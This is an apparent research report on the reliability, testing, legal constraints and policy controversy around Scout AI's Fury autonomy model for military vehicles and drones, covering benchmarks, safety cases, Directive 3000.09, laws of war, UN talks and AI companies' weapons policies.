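Robustness has improved quickly. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% success across the LIBERO-Plus changes for a model that also learns to predict how its actions will change the scene. It lists π0.5 at 85.7% and the older π0 at 53.6%. Some of that improvement may come from how researchers run the test, because a second run of π0 scored 69.4%. π0.5 still completed only 75.4% of tasks after the camera moved.

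To address the copying problem, Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, randomly rearranged the objects in the demonstrations so that none had a usual place, and gave the model an explicit list of object positions. The model scored 72% on LIBERO-PRO, against 53% for π0.5, the best earlier VLA model. To check that the model was using the positions, they shuffled the list and left the camera images unchanged. Success on one group of tasks fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, as expected if the model relies on object positions.

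RageVLA's lead is less clear than the totals suggest, because scores on changed tasks depend on which instruction the tester gives the model. On those tasks, π0.5 scored 1% on the public leaderboard. It scored 26% when other researchers took instructions from the same source as Singh and Kanjilal, whose RageVLA scored 52%. Singh and Kanjilal also trained RageVLA only once, so luck may have contributed to its score.

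### Fog, rough ground and large errors

Driving models have held up better in bad visibility than the early robot-arm models did. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026) tested Alpamayo R1, a road-driving model with 10 billion parameters, about the size reported for the models on Fury's vehicles. The test added noise, fog, darkness or glare to images from 1,996 recorded driving scenarios. The average error along a 6.4-second path was 2.00 meters with clean images, 2.09 in dense fog and 2.30 with the heaviest noise. Because the drives were recorded, errors could not build up as they can on a real trail.

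Alpamayo R1 also writes a short reason for each maneuver. When fog or noise changed the wording of that reason, the planned path shifted 5.3 times as far, on average, as when the wording stayed the same. A screen could therefore warn the operator when the explanations are unstable. But this would raise many false alarms, since darkness changed 39% of the explanations and added only about 5 centimeters to the average error.

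Small changes in the average can also hide serious errors. *RoboDriveVLM* (2025) reports that severe glare roughly doubled the average collision rate of another road model, from 0.29% to 0.57%. In the worst 5% of cases, Zhao and colleagues' off-road model was wrong by about 1.4 meters or more after three seconds, over twice its average error. An error that large could put a vehicle into a ditch beside the track.

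The best evidence from real rough terrain comes from Seong and colleagues, whose small wheeled robot avoided 96% of collisions across 117 encounters. In a set of harder scenes the rate was 85%, against 55% for the best alternative they tried. These rates are good for research but low for a supply run. A robot that gets past each obstacle 96% of the time has about a 66% chance of passing ten in a row, and at 85% the chance is 20%. A military truck is heavier and faster, so it would need a higher rate, though its developers would also have far more training data than the two hours of driving used for this robot.

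### Language models as planners

Fury's orchestrator can misread an order, write a command that a machine can't carry out, or lose track of a long plan partway through.

*ICR-Drive* (Hamid, Cui and Liang, 2026) studied misread instructions by running two driving systems, LMDrive and BEVDriver, on the same simulated routes and changing only the instructions. On short routes, both systems scored about 70 out of 100 with the original instructions. Paraphrases with the same meaning lowered LMDrive's score by 15 points and BEVDriver's by 9, and instructions that contradicted the planned route lowered both scores by about 33.

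On longer routes, paraphrases lowered BEVDriver's score by 6 points but raised LMDrive's by 5, and typing errors raised LMDrive's by 9. Since typing errors shouldn't improve driving, differences of this size may be mostly chance. Vague instructions, such as "make a turn up ahead", lowered both systems' scores on both sets of routes. This finding probably applies best to Fury, because soldiers under fire give short orders. An orchestrator could ask the commander which turn they meant, if the radio works and there is time.

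Newer general-purpose models are much better at turning instructions into valid actions. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), language models controlled a robot arm by writing each movement in JSON, the format Fury uses for vehicle commands. GPT-6 Astra completed 80.6% of attempts on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark, at its highest reasoning setting and 49.3% at medium. An open model with 27 billion parameters improved from 1.6% to 74.4% after training in simulation. It then succeeded in 60% of 30 trials on a real two-armed robot it had never encountered. Without the simulation training, the same model failed every trial on that robot.

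With only 30 trials, the true success rate on that robot could be from about 42% to 75%. The arm also came to rest after each movement before the model chose the next one, but a truck on a trail can't always stop between decisions. The results are therefore more relevant to Fury's planning than to its steering. Tang and colleagues counted an impossible arm position as a used turn and ended an attempt when a response contained no valid action. A test of Fury should likewise count invalid commands as part of its performance instead of discarding them as software errors.

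Long plans are harder than their individual steps. One model in Zhou and colleagues' tests could put a bowl on a stove and turn the stove on, but failed when told to do both in one instruction. *PermVLA* (2026) cites a test of 1,000 chains of five instructions, in which OpenVLA completed the first instruction 91.3% of the time and all five 43.5% of the time. If every step had succeeded at the first step's rate, independently of the others, it would have finished about 63% of the chains. The gap probably comes from small errors building up from one step to the next.

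All of these experiments involved a single robot or vehicle. An orchestrator must also track which machine has which task, and one machine's mistake can spoil the plan for the others. But a group has spare machines that can take over a failed task. Fury's teams could therefore have higher or lower success rates than a single robot.

### How many missions would a test need?

Suppose a mission has ten steps and each succeeds 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the mission succeeds with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. With twenty steps, the figure is about 82%. An orchestrator will do better than this if it detects and retries failed steps, and worse if its errors build up.

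A single successful mission provides almost no information about the success rate. At the usual 95% confidence level, it rules out only success rates below 5%, because a system that succeeds one time in twenty still has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first attempt.

To show that a system fails in fewer than a fraction *p* of missions, testers can run *n* missions and require that none fail. A system that fails at exactly the rate *p* would pass this test with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers need enough missions to push that probability down to 5%:

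| Failure rate to rule out | Missions needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If one mission fails, testers need 473 missions in total, instead of 299, to support the same claim about a 1% failure rate. Even a system that fails in 0.5% of missions would have only a 22% chance of completing 299 without a failure.

At five missions a day, five days a week, 299 missions would take about 12 weeks. Scout AI retrains its models overnight, so in that time the testers would be measuring dozens of versions. A new version might be better on average and still fail at something the old one could do. To get a valid figure, the company would have to freeze one version and test only that, then decide how much of the testing to repeat after each update.

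The missions must also resemble the ones the Army cares about. If Fury drives the same dry trail 299 times, the result applies only to that trail. Simulation can cheaply add many more conditions, but it may leave out mud or dust that causes real failures. *Vision-Language-Action Models* orders test methods from simulation to trials close to real use, and notes that fair comparisons increasingly combine several of them.

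*Distilling Global Traversability Priors for Image-based Affordance Prediction in Off-road Environments* (Sivaprakasam, Triest et al., 2026) describes a good model for the driving part of a Fury test. An all-terrain vehicle had to reach distant goals on five courses totaling more than 1,500 meters. An operator took over when it was about to enter dangerous terrain or had committed to a dead end, and the researchers recorded the number of interventions and the time taken. The Army could run the same test on Fury over hundreds of kilometers, at night and in snow, and on more than one make of vehicle.

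### An enemy who adapts

The arithmetic is valid only if future missions are like the test missions. Weather and terrain roughly meet this condition because they don't change in response to Fury's weaknesses, but an enemy will choose to act when Fury is weakest.

Imagine that Fury always fails in one unusual situation, which arises by chance in 1 of every 200 missions. This situation would add only 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate and would have a 22% chance of never coming up in 299 test missions. But an enemy who discovers the situation can try to create it every time. If the enemy succeeds in half of all missions, Fury will fail in at least half of all missions, even though the test was run honestly and the calculation was correct. Machines that run the same model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works on one will probably work on the rest.

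Armies already plan for this kind of contest. Trevithick (2026) reported in *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army* that deception is becoming a primary task for the US Army's own uncrewed systems. Opponents will probably try to deceive American machines too. Little of the research above covers such attempts. Priyadershi and Frtunikj, for example, tested natural fog and noise and left deliberate attacks on the images to later work.

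The Army could give a team of skilled testers time and resources to make Fury fail. Their tests would show how much effort it takes to find a weakness, and whether a vehicle stops safely or keeps going when Fury can't interpret a situation. They would not give a failure rate, because the testers would be looking for the worst cases. The team would need to repeat the tests after every major update, because an enemy would also look for new weaknesses.

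### Safety cases and Edge Case Research

No practical number of test missions can cover every danger, so engineers usually combine tests with other evidence in a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context.

A simple case for Fury might begin with the claim that a supply vehicle will not injure soldiers on foot along a trail. The developers would divide this into smaller claims: Fury recognizes people by day and at night, the vehicle can stop in time, and a separate emergency stop works if Fury fails. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as braking tests on wet ground. A reviewer then looks for gaps and might ask whether Fury would recognize a wounded soldier lying in tall grass.

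Independent protections can reduce the testing needed. If Fury misses a person in 1% of encounters and a separate sensor also misses 1%, both will miss the same person in only 0.01% of encounters, if their failures are independent. Tall grass could hide a person from both, so the safety case would have to justify assuming independence. Adding a second type of sensor would also sacrifice some of the simplicity of Scout AI's camera-only design.

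Edge Case Research, a safety engineering company in Pittsburgh, is Scout AI's partner for "independent safety case validation" under the Army's UxS contract, ASDNews reported in August 2025. According to the announcement, this would ensure that Fury met the Army's safety requirements, but an honest reviewer may conclude that it does not. Neither company seems to have published an outcome.

Edge Case Research has relevant experience. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) sets out the company's method for autonomous vehicles and describes safety cases as best practice in that field since the UL 4600 safety standard was published in 2020. The company also sells Guardian, a platform that links safety analysis to engineering and operating data to track how risks change, according to Help Net Security's *Edge Case launches Guardian, an AI platform for tracking risk*.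 Such tracking would suit a model that changes every night.

A safety case covers a particular machine in a particular setting. When the Army replaced the Infantry Squad Vehicle with the Polaris MRZR, Scout AI could reuse the structure of its argument, but it would need new evidence for every claim that depends on the vehicle, such as its stopping distance. A company that sells one AI model for many machines has to gather such evidence for each of them.

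### The developers' reply

Developers of learned systems answer these doubts by saying that their models improve with data from the field, that an operator can step in, and that hand-written software also fails off-road.

There is good evidence that more varied training data helps. When Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 varied examples, its LIBERO-Plus score rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. Success with the camera moved rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but success from new starting poses reached only 30.3%. The training also covered the same kinds of change as the test. Learning during use can also help, although a better method may add only a little. In *ROAD-VLA* (2026), a new method reached 73% in unfamiliar conditions, compared with 69% for a standard one. Scout AI's daily cycle of driving and retraining is a sensible way to collect varied data, but the company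 has published no scores from before and after retraining.

Operators can prevent some failures, as the interventions in Sivaprakasam and colleagues' trials show. If Fury went wrong in 5% of missions and operators caught four out of five mistakes, 1% of missions would still fail. But following one vehicle on a test course is easier than supervising several machines at once, which is the arrangement Scout AI is selling. Soldiers will catch a smaller share of mistakes as they direct more machines, and they can't intervene at all when the enemy has jammed the link.

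The claim about hand-written software is plausible but harder to verify. Sivaprakasam and colleagues report that standard off-road methods make short-sighted choices because their maps extend only as far as the sensors can measure distance. But the systems they compared all used learned terrain maps, so their trials don't show how often hand-written rules fail. Even if those rules fail often, that wouldn't make Fury reliable enough. To show that Fury is safer, someone would have to run it and a hand-engineered system on the same vehicle over the same ground and count the interventions. The Army's MRZR trials come close to this, but their results are not public.

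## What do US policy and the laws of war require of a weapon run by Fury?

US policy allows a weapon run by Fury to choose and attack a target without a person approving that strike. But such a weapon usually needs approval from senior Pentagon officials before development and again before the military uses it. The laws of war, which don't mention AI, require the people who plan and launch an attack to judge what it is likely to hit. That is hard if software will pick the target later. No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and a UN conference in November 2026 ended without an agreement to negotiate one.

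### The Pentagon's directive

The main US policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and the Pentagon replaced it with a new version in January 2023. Because the directive is an internal policy rather than a law, it binds the Pentagon and the armed services but not Scout AI, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

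*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense's current policy, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A drone that can do this fits the definition even if an operator is watching and able to call off the attack.

A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Its software may search for targets, track them, rank them and time the shot. The operator can select a single truck or a particular group, such as one formation of tanks, but not a type of target. A weapon ordered to destroy any tank of a given model is autonomous.

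Weapons of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and it doesn't require a human in the loop for every strike, since it includes a review process for approving autonomous weapons. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by deciding where to release a weapon, for how long and against what. In September 2025, 42 other states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. That phrase is also vague, but "control" suggests a closer link between a person and each attack.

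The military must test these weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator. This requirement partly determines what an armed Fury drone should do when jamming cuts its radio link. The drone may continue within those limits, but it must break off if it can't stay within them, because it can't receive an operator's input.

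Scout AI retrains its models every night, which is hard to reconcile with these rules. The directive requires that developers be able to reprogram a weapon quickly to correct bad behavior, which should suit the company. But after the first operational tests, the military must check that each further change hasn't damaged critical safety features. An approved weapon also needs a new senior review if its algorithms change so much that the old approval no longer covers it. The Army would probably have to approve updates in batches, months apart.

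### Senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before the military uses the weapon in operations, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the vice chairman must approve it again. The officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to bystanders and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

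Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target only equipment
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, on the same two conditions
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, which would probably include some jammers

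Under the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles, a supervised Fury drone that shot down drones attacking a supply robot would probably not need the senior review, but a drone sent to find and attack trucks would.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the military intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that some weapons that can operate fully autonomously are fielded as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". Such a drone could be exempt from senior approval only because of a setting and an instruction not to change it. But the directive forbids commanders to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption without approval.

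The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of these waivers, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

Nobody outside the government can easily find out whether Fury has been through a review. In 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Scout AI's strike on a truck in February 2026 may not have needed a review, because the directive doesn't count tests and experiments as fielding, and formal development begins only after a preliminary design review.

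### The update ordered in June 2026

The 2023 version was still in force in June 2026, when President Trump ordered a revision. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, dated 5 June, gave the secretary of war 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described the task as a rewrite, but the memorandum called only for an update that would keep up with AI and respect the chain of command.

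It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. No new version seems to be public, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the rules, although an update could have changed any of them.

A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego warned that a hurried revision could endanger American troops and their allies. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to use their judgment. A looser directive would probably help Scout AI sell Fury for armed missions sooner, but it would also remove some of the outside scrutiny that could show whether Fury works.

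### The laws of war

The laws of war apply regardless of the directive. Much of the modern law on attacks appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States has never ratified it but accepts the basic rules on protecting civilians as binding customary law.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers may target only combatants, civilians who are taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. A truck carrying shells is a military objective, but a farmer's truck of the same model is not. Attackers also may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.

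Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attackers anticipate. There is no formula for deciding what is excessive. Destroying an ammunition truck might justify some damage to an empty barn next to it, but hardly the deaths of a dozen people at a bus stop.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive.

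The 1977 treaty also requires states to check whether a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States conducts legal reviews under its own policy, and Directive 3000.09 requires them for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. Fury complicates these reviews because the same model could run on many machines. Reviewers would learn little about a Fury vehicle with a machine gun from a review of a Fury drone with a small explosive charge.

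Fury's orchestrator carries no weapon but can send an armed drone to a target, so reviewers who examine only the drone may miss the software that decided where to send it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes that the Pentagon treat this software-run chain, from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would make sense for Fury, because a new version of the orchestrator could change how every connected drone chooses targets.

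### Three uses of Fury

Fury could face very different rules depending on its job:

| Use | Category under the directive | Senior review | Main duty under the laws of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving supplies in an unarmed vehicle | None | No | Take care to spare civilians |
| Finding a target that a person then approves | Semi-autonomous weapon | No, if there is no autonomous mode | The person who approves verifies the target and weighs civilian harm |
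| Striking any target of a described type | Autonomous weapon | Yes, unless an exemption or waiver applies | The commander does both in advance, for every target Fury might choose |

**Driving supplies.** The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so the Army can buy a self-driving supply vehicle without a senior review. If the vehicle hits a pedestrian, that is an accident, not an attack, so the rule on proportionality doesn't apply. The Army must still take care to spare civilians during its operations and follow its ordinary vehicle safety rules. Mounting a gun on the vehicle would change its legal position.

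**Fury may find a target for a person to approve.** For example, a drone might send back a picture of a truck and wait for an operator's permission to attack. The operator or commander makes the legal judgment, and Fury only supplies information for it. The approval's value as a check depends on how much the operator knows. An operator who sees a box labeled "military truck" and has three seconds to press a button has hardly verified anything, even though the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. The scene may also change after the approval, so somebody has to keep watching and be able to stop the drone.

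A commander might order Fury to destroy a type of target, such as any military truck in a valley over the next hour. The commander doesn't know which trucks it will find or who will be near them, so the legal judgment has to cover all the likely cases. That may be possible in a desert where only the enemy drives, but not on a road that farmers use.

The share of Fury's attacks that hit civilians depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Fury correctly identifies 95% of military trucks and mistakes 1% of civilian trucks for military ones. If the valley contains ten military trucks and no civilian ones, Fury would attack nine or ten trucks, all of them military. If there are also 200 civilian trucks, it would attack about two of those, so roughly one attack in six would hit civilians. If there are 200 civilian trucks but only two military ones, more than half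 of its attacks would hit civilians. The software is the same in all three cases, but using it in the third would very probably be illegal.

Commanders can reduce this risk by giving Fury a smaller area and less time, or by choosing targets that civilians don't own. A tank is nearly always military, but a truck, the target in Scout AI's demonstration, is harder to classify. The plan for that demonstration is unpublished. The system could have been acting as a semi-autonomous weapon if the plan specified one particular truck, but it was acting as an autonomous weapon if the plan covered any truck that matched a description.

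### Who would answer for a wrongful strike?

If a Fury drone destroyed a farmer's truck and killed the driver, the United States would be responsible as a state, because countries answer for what their armed forces do. It might owe compensation if the strike broke the law.

It is harder to hold one person responsible for a strike when Fury chooses the target. If an operator approved the strike, investigators can ask what the operator saw, whether a reasonable person would have checked further, and whether a superior gave the operator too many drones to supervise. If Fury picked the truck from a description, investigators have to look at the decision to launch. A commander who sent the drone down a busy farm road, knowing that it often confused civilian and military trucks, could be guilty of a crime. War crimes generally require intent or at least recklessness, so a commander who relied on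 honest test results might not be guilty.

Commanders can also be guilty if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by people under them. That doctrine fits Fury badly because software can't commit a crime, so there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented. Fury could kill someone without anyone breaking criminal law, even though a soldier who deliberately did the same thing would go to prison. Soldiers can also make innocent mistakes, but investigators can question them.

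Scout AI might face a lawsuit, though the family would probably struggle to win. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court protected military contractors from some claims over faulty designs. The protection applies only if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. A learned model is hard to specify precisely, so this defense may be weaker for Fury than for the helicopter door in that case.

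If a supply vehicle caused an accident, investigators would determine who was responsible much as they do after other military accidents. They would examine the unit that sent the vehicle out, the people who certified it as safe and the companies that built it. The safety case that Edge Case Research is helping with would be important evidence, since it should record which risks the developers knew about.

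### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This treaty has 128 member states and bans or restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. A group of government experts has done most of the recent work on autonomous weapons. The members decide by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the deadline for starting treaty negotiations, so the convention's review conference in November was the main opportunity to meet it. On 22 October, 50 states called for a group to negotiate for 25 days in 2027 and produce a draft that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), summarizing reporting by the *Guardian*. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, led a push to finish a treaty within a year.

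A dispute over observers' rights disrupted the opening of the conference on 16 November, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Early that week, a clear majority supported negotiating a binding agreement by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text was then weakened. By about 2 a.m. on Saturday, it no longer promised a treaty, only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions.

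States therefore agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without deciding whether it would be binding. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" but accepted that others might view it less favorably. The outcome is mostly a defeat for supporters of a treaty, because any one state can still block it after another two years of talks.

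Løvold, who works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States. He says the United States helped to weaken the text earlier, and Russia made the decisive objections on the last night. Bot Mutiny reported that the US government largely prefers to let each state set its own controls within the existing laws of war. Russia also holds that existing law is enough.

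China's position is less clear. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, but its definition included only weapons that could not be stopped once started, which would exclude a Fury drone with a working abort command. The Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* listed China in 2023 among the countries that had consistently resisted a binding treaty, but neither Løvold nor ABC News named it among those that weakened the text in November 2026.

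Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has recommended binding rules that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't predict well enough, and limit the rest by target, area, duration and human supervision. One of the proposed limits would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature. Fury could still attack tanks under that rule, but an order to strike any truck would probably violate it.

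Support for action is much stronger in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. The Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and another a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. Russia voted against both. The resolutions called for reports and consultations but did not create binding law. Løvold argues that supporters will now have to seek a treaty outside the convention. They could do that without Russia's consent, as states did when they banned antipersonnel landmines in 1997, but the treaty would not bind the Army's use of Fury unless the United States joined it.

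### The case for a treaty and the case against

The best argument for a treaty is that existing law relies on human judgment without stating how close to the attack that judgment has to be. A commander could approve a description of a target in the morning and a drone could select a matching truck in the afternoon, without anyone deciding that this particular truck is a lawful target. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the Pentagon's directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and accountability problems of autonomous weapons. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, expresses the worry about responsibility. A treaty could require a person to approve each target, or at least set firm limits on time and place.

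Opponents of a complete ban reply that commanders have long used weapons without seeing what they hit. Artillery crews fire at map coordinates, and some missiles find their target only after launch. The legal test in such cases is what the commander could foresee. This reply is strong for a drone that searches one field for ten minutes, but much weaker for one that searches a district all day, because people and vehicles move and the commander's knowledge goes out of date. So the argument from human judgment supports limits on area, duration and targets better than it supports a complete ban.

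The best argument against a treaty is that nobody could verify it. Inspectors can count missiles, but an autonomous drone may look exactly like one that waits for human approval, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. Jamming gives armies a strong reason to cheat, since a drone that needs approval is useless when the enemy has cut its link. A treaty might then leave the soldiers of countries that comply at a disadvantage against those of countries that don't.

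Supporters can answer that rules on use are easier to check than rules on software. Investigators can establish that a drone struck a bus in a town, whatever code it was running, and a treaty could require armies to record who authorized each mission. The ban on blinding lasers has held since the 1990s without inspections. But armies had little need for those lasers, whereas drones that keep working when jammed are valuable, so the laser ban is only weak evidence that limits on such drones would hold.

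A treaty with limits would help even a country that already has sensible rules, because it would be harder to change than a national policy and would bind the other countries that joined. The US directive contains limits on time and area much like those the Red Cross wants, but a president was able to order a new version within 90 days.

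## Why do some AI companies refuse weapons work that Scout AI seeks?

The leading American AI companies are all willing to do some military work, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, won't supply AI for fully autonomous weapons because it considers today's models too unreliable. Google left a Pentagon drone-swarm contest after an internal ethics review. Scout AI's founders believe that competition with China makes this kind of work a duty.

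"Some AI companies are stepping back from defense," Colby Adcock said in Scout AI's funding announcement. "We're stepping up." He named no company, but he was most likely referring to Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon had been in the news for two months, and Bloomberg had published *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) the day before. Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* interpreted the remark as a reference to AI companies under internal pressure over military contracts. "Stepping back" fits Google better than Anthropic, because Anthropic wanted to keep its Pentagon contract and the Pentagon canceled it.

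### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each signed a contract worth up to $200 million to build AI prototypes for the military. Biddle (2026) found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that the intended uses ranged from logistics to "warfighting". Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

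In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept.

On 26 February, Amodei refused to let the Pentagon use Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called partially autonomous weapons vital and accepted that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense", but objected that current models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon make these weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. Amodei's objection to mass surveillance didn't depend on reliability. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements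 and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides publicly opposed much the same things but disagreed about whether a supplier could put such limits in a contract. "Human involvement" is a loose phrase, since Pentagon policy allows some weapons to select targets without a person approving each strike.

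On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Neither cited a legal authority (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*, 2026). The label lets the government exclude a company from defense contracts over dangers such as spying or sabotage. According to Amodei, the government had never applied it to an American company. On 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

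The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. A federal judge in San Francisco blocked one of the designations that month. In August the judge ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for its public comments on the safe use of Claude, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

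The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., which upheld the second designation on 25 September by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a danger, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. Because the second designation stood, Anthropic's victory in San Francisco did not reopen Pentagon contracts to the company.

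On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported. The court had not decided by mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

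A win might come too late to restore Anthropic's position. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had already moved to other companies' models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

### Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI

The other three companies gave the Pentagon broader permission than Anthropic would. (SpaceXAI is the current name of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.)

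| Company | Terms for classified work | Drone-swarm contest |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Refused "any lawful use" | Submitted a proposal |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Advanced, then withdrew |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes", in the cloud only | Advanced |
| SpaceXAI | Similar to Google's and OpenAI's | Advanced |

Anthropic entered the drone swarm contest while it was arguing with the Pentagon over the company's limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026). Entering may have been consistent with those limits, because software can coordinate drones and still leave the choice of target to a person.

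Google left the contest on 11 February, after the Pentagon had accepted its proposal. Records that Bloomberg reviewed linked the decision to the ethics review. Google officially cited a lack of resources, and a spokesperson said it preferred "initiatives where our models are most effective", according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. The ethics review and the lack of resources may both have contributed to the decision.

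Google's employees have pushed for limits on military work for years. The company's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons, but it dropped that commitment in February 2025. A year later, more than 100 employees asked for restrictions on Gemini, Google's main AI model, like those Anthropic places on Claude, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* reports that management instead opened Gemini to classified networks in April. Google declined to build a swarm controller but placed few limits on how the military uses its general-purpose model.

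OpenAI reached its own classified deal on the day of the orders against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", one of which bars using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The contract is weaker, because it forbids the system to direct such weapons independently only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Under current policy, the clause by itself would not prohibit an autonomous weapon that the Pentagon had approved.

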